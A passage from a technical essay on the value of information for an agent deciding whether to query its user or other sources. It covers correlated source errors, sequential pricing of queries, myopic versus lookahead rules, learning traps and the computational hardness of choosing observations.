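This evidence is weaker than the evidence for models. Kohli simulated ten annotators at a time by drawing labels from the pooled answers to each item, rather than tracking individual annotators. The simulated annotators share errors only because some items divide or mislead people in general. The method cannot detect errors that two particular annotators share because they had the same training or talked to each other. Kohli also treats the majority answer in the same pool as the right one, so a mistake that most people make doesn't count as an error.

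People who work from the same material may overlap far more. Clemen's review describes a study of balance-of-payments forecasts in which correlations among three human forecasters ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. Combining their forecasts with those of statistical models still improved accuracy, which suggests the models used information the forecasters had missed.

### When few cases have a known answer

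An agent with no record of shared errors can still use each source's error rate to limit how often both could be wrong. Two sources cannot both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong. If their error rates add up to more than 100%, both must be wrong at least as often as the amount over 100%. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, the error rates are 10% and 5%. Both sources would be wrong in 0.5% of cases if their errors were independent, but they could both be wrong in up to 5%, so knowing only each source's accuracy leaves a tenfold range between the independent rate and the upper limit.

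They also propose a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. It presents both sources with a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", where exactly one must be true. If both sources accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose that over 100 such pairs, both sources accept the false claim 10 times, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The check shows that they share errors on at least 6% of the pairs. It misses the other 4%, where both sources accept only the false claim. In tests on 15 open models, the check caught between 5% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on how the models' verdicts were read. A low result therefore doesn't prove that the sources are independent.

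A modest set of trusted reference answers does better. In Kohli's data, the effective number settled after about 200 items. When a reference answer is wrong, two sources that are both right appear to share an error. But Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the reference answers moved the estimated correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. Mistakes that follow a pattern could distort the estimate more.

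Some algorithms try to avoid the need for trusted answers by inferring each source's accuracy from the agreement among sources. The best-known, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, assumes that sources make errors independently, given the right answer. That assumption fails when sources share errors. On Kohli's main dataset, the method was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote.

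If there are no usable records, people can estimate the correlation by judgment. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) tested several ways of eliciting these estimates. Direct estimates varied less than those derived from other kinds of question, and averaging the results of several methods could improve the estimates.

The agent can also choose sources that are likely to make different errors, though using different suppliers doesn't guarantee this. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different model families. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the models' verdicts another way, this share rose slightly. Their formula explains the small gain. Even independent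 sources share some errors by chance, and a less correlated partner may also be less accurate. A source with different evidence, such as a record the other source has never seen, seems a better choice than another model that reads the same text, though the agent should still test it on a few cases.

### How an error in the correlation changes the price

In the running example, the user and the colleague are each right 90% of the time. At high stakes, a wrong choice loses 300 and the agent holds back when their answers conflict. With error correlation r, they conflict in 18% × (1 − r) of cases, and the colleague's answer is worth

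v(colleague given user) = 18(1 − r)

If the colleague charges 10, the agent should ask only if the correlation r is below 0.44. When r is 0.5, an agent that assumes independence will pay up to 18 for an answer worth 9. At low stakes, the second answer is worth 0 at any correlation, so the agent has no reason to measure r.

The value of the less reliable sources, which are right 70% of the time, is more sensitive to correlation. At high stakes, each is worth nothing alone and the pair is worth 22 − 42r, where r is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0.3 cuts the pair's value from 22 to 9.4, and above about 0.52 the pair is worth nothing.

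Small samples make these prices uncertain. Suppose the two 90% sources are both wrong in 5% of cases, which corresponds to r = 0.44 and a price of 10. A sample of 100 cases will contain between 3 and 7 shared errors about three-quarters of the time. If the agent knows that each source is 90% accurate, its estimate of the price will then be between 6 and 14. Each extra shared error lowers the estimate by 2.

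The agent can sometimes get a better estimate without knowing any right answers. At high stakes, all of the value of the colleague's answer comes from cases where the two sources conflict. If the sources are equally accurate, holding back gains an average of 100 per conflict, so the colleague's answer is worth 100 times the conflict rate. If the true rate is 10%, counting conflicts in 1,000 past cases will usually give an estimated value between 8 and 12. An agent that doubts the sources are equally accurate can check the right answer in a sample of the conflicts and ignore the agreements.

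This shortcut doesn't work for the 70% sources, because the agent acts only when they agree and needs to know how often they are wrong when they do. Suppose they conflict 42% of the time, as independent 70% sources would. If each were right only 65% of the time, the pair would be worth 2 instead of 22 at the same conflict rate. For these sources, the agent should focus its checks on cases where they agree.

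Estimating the correlation between forecasts' errors can help an agent decide whether to buy another forecast, even when it doesn't help combine the ones the agent already has. Clemen's review reports that weighted averages based on estimated correlations performed poorly. In one simulation with fewer than 30 observations, positive correlations and roughly equal variances, assuming independence gave better forecasts than using the estimated correlation. Two equally accurate forecasts deserve equal weight whatever their correlation, so ignoring the correlation does not harm their average. But the correlation does affect whether the second forecast is worth buying. In the repair-bill example, that forecast is worth 16.7 if the errors are independent and 7.1 if r is 0.5.

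## Pricing a query when the same facts may arrive later

So far, we have assumed that the agent knows which other sources are available, but an agent deciding whether to interrupt its user often doesn't. The user may have answered the same question in an email that the agent hasn't found yet, or a colleague may reply within the hour. The agent has to estimate the value of asking before it knows what else it will learn.

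### The sequential price

At each step, the agent can ask, search, wait or act. A plan sets out its next step and what it will do after every possible result. The sequential price of a query is the expected payoff of the best plan that starts with the query, before subtracting the query's cost, minus the expected payoff of the best plan that starts any other way. The second plan may include the same query later, so asking now can be worth very little even when the answer is valuable.

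To find the best plans, the agent works backwards from the deadline. Let V_t(b) be the expected payoff of the best plan when the agent has beliefs b and t steps left. These beliefs cover what may still arrive as well as the state θ. At the deadline the agent can only act, so V_0(b) is the expected payoff of the best act. Before that,

V_t(b) = max{ V_0(b), max_s ( E[V_{t−1}(b_s)] − c_s ) }

where s is a possible next step, c_s is its cost, and b_s is what the agent will believe after seeing the result. Waiting counts as a step, with the cost of delay as its price. This is a Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It values each position by the best next step, on the assumption that the agent will also choose well afterwards.

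A myopic estimate replaces V_{t−1} with V_0 and compares the result only with acting now.

### Asking now or waiting

In the earlier low-stakes choice, the user's answer is right 90% of the time and worth 40. Suppose a record containing the same answer, including any mistakes, becomes available for free before the deadline with probability q = 0.5.

If the agent can ask only now, asking gives an expected payoff of 90 before the fee. Not asking gives 90 if the record appears and 50 if it doesn't, or 70 on average. The price of the question therefore falls from 40 to 20. If the record appears with probability q, the price is 40(1 − q), because the answer helps only when the record doesn't appear.

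Usually the agent can also wait and ask only if the record doesn't appear. Suppose a question costs c = 10 whether the agent asks it now or later, and waiting costs d = 3.

| Plan | Expected payoff after costs |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 50 |
| Wait for the record and never ask | 67 |
| Ask now | 80 |
| Wait, and ask only if the record doesn't appear | 82 |

The last plan gives 90 − 3 − 0.5 × 10 = 82. Asking now would give 90 before the fee, so its sequential price is 90 − 82 = 8, which is less than the fee of 10. A myopic agent would value the question at 40, compare that with the fee of 10, and interrupt the user.

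Asking now costs c, while waiting costs d plus a probability 1 − q of paying c later. Asking now is therefore better only when

qc < d

The left side is the fee the agent can expect to save by waiting, and the right side is the loss from waiting. The value of the answer doesn't appear in the rule because the agent ends up with the same information under both plans. The agent should still wait when the stakes are high and the answer is worth 60. The stakes determine whether the answer is worth having at all, but an agent that uses them to decide when to ask will interrupt people too early.

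The stakes do matter if the user might become unreachable while the agent waits. Let r be the probability of this. At low stakes, the value of asking now becomes 3 + 0.5 × [10(1 − r) + 40r], or 8 + 15r, because an agent that can't reach the user loses the answer's full value of 40. The agent should ask now if r is above about 13%. At high stakes, the threshold is 8%.

The same rule applies to a search that costs d and finds the record with probability q. Searching first gives 90 − d − (1 − q)c, so the agent should search before asking when d is less than qc, which is 5 with these numbers. Repeated searches need more care because each failure makes it less likely that the record exists.

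The rule depends on the record completely replacing the user's answer. Suppose that, at high stakes, the record is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the user's. The answer is then worth 18 even to an agent that has the record, so the agent will pay the fee of 10 whether or not the record arrives. Because waiting no longer saves the fee, the agent gets 56 whether it asks before or after waiting. An agent that asked only when the record failed to appear would get 52.

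### When a promised signal raises the price

Information that is due to arrive can also make a question more valuable. At high stakes, two answers that are each 70% accurate, with independent errors, are worth 22 together but nothing alone, so if one is certain to arrive free, the other is worth 22. At low stakes, knowing that one will arrive free reduces the value of the other from 20 to 0.

At low stakes, the agent starts out indifferent between its two options, so any evidence can tip its choice. In *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023) model both this case and the case where the agent already leans toward one option. The agent can buy weak signals with independent errors, and knows that some free ones will follow. If the agent is exactly indifferent, the free signals discourage buying. If it leans toward one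 option, a single weak signal may be unable to change the decision by itself, and the promise of more can make it worth buying.

The researchers tested this on 156 undergraduates, who guessed whether a jar was red or blue. Sixty of the jar's 100 balls matched its colour. Each student saw four randomly drawn balls free and could buy up to five more, at a price that varied between 0 and 100 experimental dollars a ball. A right guess paid 1,000 and a wrong one 300. They varied how many of the free balls the students saw before deciding what to buy.

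Suppose a student has seen all four free balls, and three are red. The student is 69% sure that the jar is red. One or two more balls can't justify switching to blue, so they are worth nothing. Three more balls are worth about 15.5, because all three might be blue, which would justify switching. A student who has seen only two balls, both red, is also 69% sure. But two more free balls are coming, so a single purchased ball brings the total to three and is worth the full 15.5.

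As predicted, students who leaned towards one colour bought more when free balls were still to come, and students with evenly balanced evidence bought less, though the authors describe the match with the prediction as qualitative.

When an agent's sources copy one another, free information can crowd out purchases even if the agent isn't indifferent. At high stakes the agent prefers to hold back, but a free copy of the user's answer with a 50% chance of arriving would still cut the now-or-never price from 60 to 30. Aycinena and colleagues' conclusion that crowding out happens only in the special case of indifference is therefore too broad for such an agent.

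### Why a little information can be worth nothing

In 1984, Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under fairly general conditions, the marginal value of a very small amount of information is zero. If a larger amount is valuable, the value of information therefore can't be concave, because at some point a further unit must add more than the one before.

In the running example, the answer is worth nothing at high stakes until the probability p that the user is right reaches 75%. Above that, its value rises by 4 for every percentage point. At low stakes, the agent is indifferent to begin with, so the answer's value starts rising as soon as p exceeds 50%, by 1 for every percentage point.

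Even an indifferent agent may gain almost nothing from the first small effort put into a search, for example when accuracy rises with the square of effort. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition on the information under which its marginal value starts at zero, whatever the decision-maker's preferences.

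The shape of the value curve also depends on how the amount of information is measured. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that one natural measure makes the value of information concave everywhere, and that another almost never does. An agent can sometimes choose the units in which it acquires information. At high stakes, a vague answer from the user may be worthless, but a 10% chance of getting the full 90% answer is worth 6, and a 20% chance is worth 12. A chance of a proper reply can therefore be a better choice than a rough reply for certain.

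### Stopping too early

An agent that looks only one step ahead won't ask for a first answer that has no value alone, even if several answers together would be valuable. Suppose that at high stakes the agent can consult any number of colleagues, each right 70% of the time with independent errors, and each answer costs 8. The first answer is worth nothing alone, so the one-step agent neither asks nor acts, and gets 0. An agent that plans further ahead could keep asking until one option leads by a fixed number of answers, and then act.

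| Lead required | Answers bought on average | How often the agent is right | Expected payoff after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 84.5% | 10.3 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 92.7% | 19.6 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 96.7% | 12.2 |

Waiting for a lead of three is best, so the first answer has a sequential price of 27.6 (the 19.6 plus its own fee of 8), compared with a myopic price of 0.

Giving a myopic agent the first answer free would only partly fix this. The agent would buy a second answer and, if the two agreed, stop at a lead of two, because the next answer would add only 7.2 to the payoff of acting immediately, which is less than the fee. But continuing is worth the fee, because the agent can keep asking if the next answer disagrees.

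Researchers who study how to choose the best of several options call the corresponding myopic rule the knowledge gradient. The decision-maker is uncertain about each option's quality and can take noisy measurements. Under the rule, they measure the option expected to bring the largest immediate improvement in the final choice. *Optimal Learning* (Powell and Ryzhov, 2018) describes how this rule fails when measurements are noisy. The value of repeated measurements then follows an S-curve, which barely rises at first, then climbs steeply and levels off.

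In one of their cases, an option trails the current best by 5 units. The standard deviation is 1.5 for the uncertainty about its quality and 2.5 for the noise in each measurement. Their formula makes ten measurements worth about five million times as much as one. Even ten are worth little, since the option is unlikely to overtake the leader, but a rule that ranks options by the value of a single measurement can easily misjudge which ones are worth measuring ten times.

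*Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) shows that when measurements are noisy, it can be better to ignore most of the options. Suppose you have 50 options that look identical, such as untried basketball players, and can make 50 measurements. If the noise variance is half the variance in quality between options, the best way to divide the measurements evenly is to measure each option once. If the noise variance is 16 times the variance in quality, it is better to pick eight options arbitrarily, divide the measurements among them and ignore the other 42. For normally distributed qualities, the option you choose is then on average about 0.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.55 if you measure every option once.

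Measuring every option once treats the options equally, but it leaves every measurement on the flat part of the curve, where it adds little value. The same could happen to an agent that asks many unreliable sources one quick question each about many options.

Binary answers make the problem worse. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) examines the knowledge gradient for choosing a fixed number of top candidates from people's ratings and comparisons. A single binary answer can shift the estimates by only a limited amount. If the leading candidates are far enough ahead, no single answer can change the selection, so the knowledge gradient assigns every question a value of zero, even when the selection is still likely to be wrong. The rule then can't rank the questions and needs a fallback, such as choosing at random.

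Frazier and Powell's remedy is to calculate the value of repeating each measurement n times, divide it by n, and score the measurement by the highest average for any n. At high stakes, the averages for one to four 70% answers are 0, 11, 8.7 and 10, so the score is 11 per answer and the agent asks when the fee is 8. The method assumes that the budget covers the repetitions, and Powell and Ryzhov suggest tuning the number of repetitions when it may not. Iqbal and Rainforth use the method in their 2026 tests, recalculating the scores after every observation and never counting more repetitions than the remaining budget allows.

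### When one step ahead is enough

The knowledge gradient is optimal when the decision-maker has one measurement left. Powell and Ryzhov add that it is also optimal for any number of measurements if beliefs are normally distributed and there are only two options. With more options and unlimited measurements, it eventually finds the best one.

*Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2018) gives much broader results for a decision-maker who picks from several correlated sources in every round. The unknowns and the errors are jointly normal. One unknown determines the payoff, and the others can represent biases that several sources share. The myopic rule takes whichever observations most reduce the variance of the unknown that determines the payoff.

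For almost any set of sources in their model, the best plan becomes myopic after a finite number of rounds, whatever the payoffs and however much the decision-maker discounts the future. The myopic rule is optimal from the start if the decision-maker takes a large enough block of observations in every round. It is also optimal from the start, with blocks of any size, if observing one source never changes the relative value of the others, as with a main source that has several independent biases, where each bias has its own source.

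One of their examples shows how the myopic rule can go wrong and recover. Suppose the first source reports the quantity of interest minus a bias, the second reports that bias minus a second bias, and the third reports the second bias. The quantity and the two biases are independent, each with variance 1, and every observation adds independent noise with variance 1.

The best five observations are four from the first source and one from the second. The best six are three from the first, two from the second and one from the third. An agent that already has the best five can't reach the best six, because it has already taken four from the first source. The second and third sources are complements, and a one-step rule can take from only one of them at a time.

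After six observations, the myopic agent's variance is 0.459, only slightly above the best possible value of 0.455. For its seventh observation, it uses the source it had left out and again has the best possible set.

In this setting, the myopic rule can fail only when sources are complementary. With normal distributions, the remaining variance depends on which sources the agent has observed, not on what they reported. A lower variance is better for every decision about that unknown. The agent can therefore choose its sources on a fixed schedule, and the myopic schedule is optimal if the best set of t + 1 observations always contains the best set of t.

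Complementarity fades as observations accumulate. In the example, the agent's beliefs about what the three sources measure start out correlated, because a bias that raises one report lowers another. After many observations, the agent knows each quantity mostly from the source that measures it, and its remaining errors are almost uncorrelated. Another observation from a source then reduces the value of that source but hardly changes the value of the others. Liang and colleagues stress that this depends on beliefs becoming less correlated, and that precise beliefs alone are not enough. If the agent starts with precise beliefs, the process takes longer, because each noisy observation changes them less.

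It is less clear how much these results help an agent that buys one answer at a time. The paper's large-block guarantee applies to blocks of at least 8(R + 1)K^1.5 observations, where K is the number of sources and R is larger when the starting beliefs are more precise or more correlated. With three sources, that is at least 42 observations a round. Smaller blocks may be enough, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

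The results also assume that every source costs the same in a given round. They determine which source the agent should observe next, but not when it should stop. In the example with the 70% colleagues, all the sources are equivalent, so the myopic agent can't choose the wrong one, but it still loses 19.6 by not asking. Looking one step ahead may therefore be enough to choose between similar sources but not to decide whether to ask at all.

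The results still hold when free signals arrive in every round, but they are weaker for other distributions. With enough data, beliefs should still become less correlated, but the authors expect the myopic rule to become optimal only eventually, and only for certain decisions, such as predicting the unknown.

### Learning traps

Liang and colleagues also exclude redundant sources by assuming that the agent needs every source to pin down the quantity of interest. *Complementary Information and Learning Traps* (Liang and Mu, 2018) drops this assumption. In its model, agents act in sequence, and each makes one observation, predicts the unknown, and leaves the result for everyone who follows. Each agent picks the source that most improves its own prediction.

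Suppose the unknown is ω, there is one bias b, and each observation adds independent noise with variance 1. The agents can choose from three sources:

- *Direct* reports ω.
- *Amplified* reports 3ω + b.
- *Calibration* reports b.

One observation each from *amplified* and *calibration* gives an estimate of 3ω with a noise variance of 2. Dividing by 3 gives an estimate of ω with an error variance of 2/9, compared with 1/2 for two *direct* observations. In the long run, alternating between *amplified* and *calibration* adds 9/4 per observation to the estimate's precision (one divided by its variance), while *direct* adds 1.

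But if the first agent knows little about b, it prefers *direct*. On its own, *amplified* measures ω with an error variance of (1 + variance of b)/9, which exceeds 1, the error variance of *direct*, when the variance of b is above 8. *Calibration* on its own gives no information about ω. So the first agent observes *direct* and learns nothing about b, and the second agent and every later one make the same choice for the same reason. If the variance of b starts below 8, the first agent chooses *amplified*, the next finds *calibration* most useful, and later agents keep using these two sources, which are the better pair.

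Liang and Mu compare this with research on sleep loss and depression. Developing a better way to measure dopamine in the brain might help the field, but a researcher who needs a result now does better with existing methods. Similarly, an assistant that starts each task afresh and keeps a shared log might ask the user the same kind of question every time, because learning to read the user's shorthand notes would not be worth the effort within a single task. *Overabundant Information and Learning Traps* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, attributes the problem to this split between who does the work of learning about a bias and who benefits from it.

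Adding a source can therefore make learning worse. Without *direct*, the agents would have to use the better pair. If the source added to the better pair instead reported ω + b, there would be no trap, because the agents would still have to learn about b.

More generally, let K be the number of unknowns, counting ω and all the biases. If the agents can't identify ω with fewer than K sources, they have to learn about every bias. They then come to judge all the sources correctly and settle on the best set, whatever their starting beliefs. If some smaller set is enough to identify ω, and the sources are otherwise in general position, some starting beliefs trap the agents in that set.

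In the example, looking one step further ahead is enough to escape. An agent that makes two observations before predicting will choose *amplified* and *calibration*, since together they beat two *direct* observations however little it knows about b. For the general case, Liang and Mu similarly propose rewarding predictions that use information gathered over many periods. They also show that a planner can restore efficient learning by providing enough kinds of free information. In the example, one free *calibration* result would be enough, because it reduces the variance of b to below 1 and makes *amplified* the best choice for the next agent.

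How much a trap lowers agents' payoffs depends on whether the unknown ω keeps changing. If ω is fixed, trapped agents learn it more slowly but still learn it eventually, and their payoff loss shrinks towards zero. If ω and the biases drift over time, the agents always need fresh information, and Liang and Mu show that the average loss can be arbitrarily large.

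## Calculating beyond the next query

Working backwards from the deadline gives the right price for a query when others may follow, but the work soon grows out of reach. Suppose an agent has n yes-or-no tests available. It can stop, or it can pick one of the n tests and then follow some plan for the remaining tests after each of the two results. The number of possible plans is therefore

P(n) = 1 + n × P(n − 1)²

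where P(0) = 1, because an agent with no tests left can only stop.

| Tests | Possible plans | Positions to evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 244 | 27 |
| 4 | 238,145 | 81 |
| 5 | about 284 billion | 243 |
| 10 | a number with 393 digits | 59,049 |
| 20 | a number with over 400,000 digits | about 3.5 billion |

The agent doesn't have to list the plans. If the order of the tests doesn't affect their results, the agent only needs to track whether each test is untried, positive or negative, which gives 3ⁿ positions for n tests. Five or even ten tests are therefore easy, but each extra test triples the work, and 30 tests have about 206 trillion positions.

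### Why there is no general shortcut

Krause and Guestrin (2014) proved in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that this growth is hard to avoid. A graphical model is a diagram showing which unknowns directly affect which others. In the kind called naive Bayes, one hidden state affects every observation, and the observations are independent once that state is known. Even though updating beliefs in such a model takes only multiplication, computing the decision value of a set of observations is #P-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem in #P, a class of counting problems such as finding how many settings of a row of switches satisfy a list of rules. No known algorithm solves #P-complete problems in polynomial time.

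Suppose a machine has n yes-or-no sensors and is either sound or has one of several faults, all equally likely. Each fault fixes the readings of three particular sensors, and every other reading is a coin toss. Running the machine gains 1 if it is sound and loses 1 if it is faulty. Readings that fit a fault make that fault eight times as likely as a sound machine, so the operator runs the machine only if the readings rule out every fault. To find the sensors' value, we therefore have to count the patterns of readings that rule out every fault. With 20 sensors, there are about a million patterns to check.

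Approximating the answer can be just as hard as calculating it exactly. Krause and Guestrin showed that no efficient method can guarantee a value within any given factor of the true one unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. In the machine example, even deciding whether the sensors have any value requires searching for a pattern that rules out every fault.

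Choosing the best set of observations is even harder in a polytree, a model whose links form no loops but in which one variable can have several causes. There the problem is NP^PP-complete. NP contains problems whose solutions are quick to check, and PP contains questions about majorities, such as whether more than half of all switch settings satisfy the rules. Checking a proposed solution to an NP^PP problem can require answering a majority question. Here the proposed solution is a set of observations, and checking it means computing its decision value.

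These results describe how the worst cases grow, so exact answers may still be possible for small problems or for models with a helpful structure. Krause and Guestrin change the goal in a companion paper, *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012), by maximising information gain instead. Greedy selection has guarantees for this goal, but information gain can rank questions differently from decision value.

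### How an observation splits a chain

In a chain, each variable depends directly only on its neighbours, as the temperature at noon might depend on the temperatures at 11:00 and 13:00. Krause and Guestrin found an efficient exact method for chains. It assumes that an observation reveals a variable exactly, and that the total payoff is a sum of payoffs that each depend on one variable.

Once the agent knows the noon temperature, the morning readings add nothing to its estimates for the afternoon. The payoff from the hours between two readings therefore depends only on those two readings, and each stretch becomes a separate problem. If every reading uses one unit of the budget, the method works as follows:

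1. For every pair of hours a and b, calculate L(a, b, 0), the expected payoff from the hours between them if the agent reads a and b but nothing in between.
2. Allow k readings inside the stretch. Try each hour j as the first of them, and keep the best result, or make no further reading if that is better:

   L(a, b, k) = max{ L(a, b, 0), max_j [ r_j − c_j + L(a, j, 0) + L(j, b, k − 1) ] }

Here r_j is the expected payoff from hour j once the agent knows its value, and c_j is the cost of reading it. The stretch before j gets no readings because j is the first hour read.
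3. Increase k until it reaches the budget. Adding an imaginary hour at each end makes the whole chain one stretch. Tracing back the best choices then gives the set of hours to read.

Suppose a pump is equally likely to be on or off and has a 10% chance of switching from one hour to the next. An agent guesses the pump's setting for each of seven hours, earns 1 for each correct guess, and can look up two of those hours in a log. Its guess is right 90% of the time one hour away from a reading, 82% two hours away and 75.6% three hours away. When an hour has a reading on each side, the agent's best guess is the setting shown by the nearer one.

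If the agent reads hour 2 first, it earns 0.9 from hour 1 and 1 from hour 2. Hours 3 to 7 are then a separate problem with one reading left, and reading hour 6 adds 4.52, for a total of 6.42. A greedy agent would start at hour 4 because that is the best single reading, but its second reading could then bring the total to at most 6.28.

For n variables and a budget of B readings, the method needs about Bn³/6 payoff calculations. With 100 variables and ten readings, that is about 1.7 million calculations, compared with 17 trillion possible sets of ten variables.

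A second version finds the best plan when the agent can choose each reading after seeing the last. It keeps a separate value for each possible result at the ends of a stretch. It also divides the remaining budget between the two sides of each new reading, since a surprising result may make an earlier hour worth checking. If each variable has d possible values, the number of calculations rises to about d³B²n³/6. The finished plan is a compact table, so even a small battery-powered sensor can follow it.

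The method extends to trees with few branches, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of branch ends. Linking just two chains makes the problem NP^PP-complete again, because information can pass from one chain to the other and back. Noise also breaks the separation, because if the noon reading is uncertain, the morning readings still help predict the afternoon. Tolpin and Shimony (2009) note in *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* that their selection problem, which allows noisy measurements, is NP-hard even on a chain.

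### What the chain method achieved

Krause and Guestrin published an early version of this work in 2005. Their first experiment used 19 days of temperatures from sensors at Intel's Berkeley laboratory. The task was to choose which of a day's 24 hourly readings to take. When the budget covered fewer than about half the hours, the optimal methods reduced uncertainty by several percent more than either greedy selection or evenly spaced readings. With larger budgets, the greedy and optimal methods chose almost the same readings.

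The task in the second experiment was to find the boundaries of CpG islands, stretches of DNA that often lie near the start of genes. The algorithm chose which bases in a 50-base window to ask an expert about. After six answers, the classification error was 25% lower than with greedy selection. But the two methods had similar expected scores on the confidence measure they were maximising, so that measure was an imperfect guide to accuracy.

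The third experiment asked experts to label words as parts of names of people, places or organisations. Three labels in a 50-word sequence raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than five percent. In one case, the automatic system misclassified both words of "P. Simmons". An expert's label for "Simmons" also corrected "P.", so asking about both words would have been redundant.

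The fourth was a trial in a real building, where three light sensors helped control lamps and blinds. The exact problem is intractable with several linked sensors, so the researchers optimised one sensor's schedule while holding the others fixed, moved to the next, and repeated this until the gains became small. They also used only each sensor's latest reading, which can only understate the value of the schedule. The procedure can settle on a schedule that could be improved only by changing several sensors at once. Still, one reading per sensor each day gave results close to continuous sensing, and the network's battery life could triple without a significant loss.

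### Ranking sources without numbers

An analyst can sometimes use the model's diagram to rule out sources before calculating anything. In *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, Poh and Horvitz (2013) proved that if knowing X would make Y irrelevant to the payoff, perfect information about Y is never worth more than perfect information about X. This assumes that the decision affects neither variable.

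Suppose a refund depends on the delivery date, and the weather matters only because it may have delayed the delivery. If both facts cost the same to learn exactly, the agent should never choose to learn the weather instead of the date. This rule leaves many pairs of facts unranked. It also doesn't cover unreliable answers, and an exact weather record may be worth more than a customer's vague memory of the date.

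### Pricing a growing set of tests

Heckerman and colleagues designed their approximation for a decision between two acts, with two possible states and many tests. The agent first calculates the one-step net value of each test (its value minus its cost) and runs the best test if that value is positive. If no test has a positive net value, the agent ranks the tests by net value and evaluates the first two together, then the first three, and so on. If any of these sets is worth more than it costs, the agent runs the top-ranked test and starts again. With n tests, the agent evaluates at most n sets in each round, instead of every possible set.

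Calculating the exact value of m yes-or-no tests still requires adding up 2ᵐ patterns of results. For large sets, the method uses weights of evidence instead. The weight of a result is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability in one state and its probability in the other. If the tests are independent given the state, their weights add, and the agent acts when the total passes a threshold. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent weights is roughly normally distributed, so the agent only needs to add up the means and variances of the tests' weights to estimate how often the total will pass the threshold.

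In the running example at high stakes, each answer from a colleague who is right 70% of the time adds a weight of 0.85 for one option or the other, and the agent needs a total of 1.10 before it acts. The agent can also hold back, but the same calculation works with a threshold on each side.

| Independent 70% answers | Exact value | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 22 | 19 |
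| 5 | 44 | 47 |
| 10 | 71 | 72 |

The agent should calculate the value of small sets directly, since the approximation gives a single worthless answer a value of 7. Correlation causes a much larger error. If ten colleagues repeat the same 70% answer, their answers are worth nothing, but a formula that assumes independence values them at 72. Heckerman and colleagues suggest merging dependent tests into groups that are independent of one another, which is practical when the groups are small.

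The method also assumes that the agent will buy every answer in a set, so it ignores the option of stopping partway. At a fee of 8, four answers cost 32 and are worth 40, so the agent buys the first one, which a one-step agent would refuse. But it still stops at a lead of two, because even a pair of further answers would add 15.2 and cost 16 if it had to buy both. It gets 10.3, instead of the 19.6 it could get by waiting for a lead of three.

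The ranking can also miss complements. A coded message and its key may rank far apart, and the method then evaluates them together only as part of a larger, more expensive set. The 1991 paper didn't test the method against one-step selection, and its authors expected the results to vary by field.

### Repeating the same measurement

Tolpin and Shimony consider an agent that has to choose one of several options and can take repeated, noisy measurements of each. Their "semi-myopic" methods estimate the value of batches of measurements, take one measurement from the best batch, and recalculate. The computing time depends on which batches are considered. Considering every batch takes exponential time, while considering only single measurements gives the usual one-step estimate.

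Their preferred rule, "blinkered", considers batches of any number of measurements, but each batch measures only one option. If values are normally distributed and the budget allows n measurements, the rule takes at most n times as much computation as a one-step estimate. It resembles Frazier and Powell's remedy for the knowledge gradient, but compares batches by total value minus cost instead of average value per measurement.

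Regret in the simulations was the payoff lost by not choosing the best option, including the cost of measurements. The blinkered rule reduced average regret by 0.15 with two options, where the maximum possible reduction was 0.5, and by 0.27 with four. With five options and ten measurements, considering every batch was only slightly better than the blinkered rule, so most of the benefit came from allowing repetition.

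The blinkered rule fails when measurements of different options are useful together. In one test, neighbouring options had related values, and a rule that allowed one measurement of each option did better than the blinkered rule once the relationship was strong enough. For free measurements with a fixed budget, the blinkered rule has only a weak guarantee. It gets at least 1/n of the best possible value for n options, provided that measurements of different options are never worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

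### Looking a few steps ahead

Limited lookahead assumes the agent will act after k queries and works backwards from that point. With n questions that each have m possible answers, it examines about (nm)ᵏ branches. For ten yes-or-no questions, this is 20 branches at one step, 400 at two and 8,000 at three. The agent usually repeats the search after every answer, so an agent using two-step lookahead can still ask many questions.

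*Depth or Description?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested how much looking further ahead helps. A correct prediction scored 1, a wrong one scored -1 and abstaining scored 0, before deductions for the questions asked. In one artificial task, a context question reveals nothing about the right answer but shows which other questions are informative. On that task, looking three steps ahead scored 0.037 higher than looking two steps ahead. On 27 tasks built from nine real datasets, the average gain was only 0.010, with a margin of error that included zero.

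Rollout, an alternative that needs less computation, tries each possible first question and assumes that the agent then follows a simple rule. Sengupta's rule was to ask whichever question gives the most information about the hidden cause, and to stop when further questions are no longer worth asking. For ten yes-or-no questions and four steps, rollout examines about 160 branches instead of 160,000. On the artificial task, it came within 0.003 of three-step lookahead with about a twelfth of the search.

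Rollout depends on how the designer describes the hidden cause. Suppose the right answer is whether two coins differ, and the agent can ask about either coin or about an irrelevant fact with four possible values. If the description of the cause includes the irrelevant fact, asking about it appears most informative. With two questions, each subtracting c from the payoff, the rule's payoff falls from 1 − 2c to 0. Exact lookahead is unaffected, because the true relation between the answers and the payoff hasn't changed.

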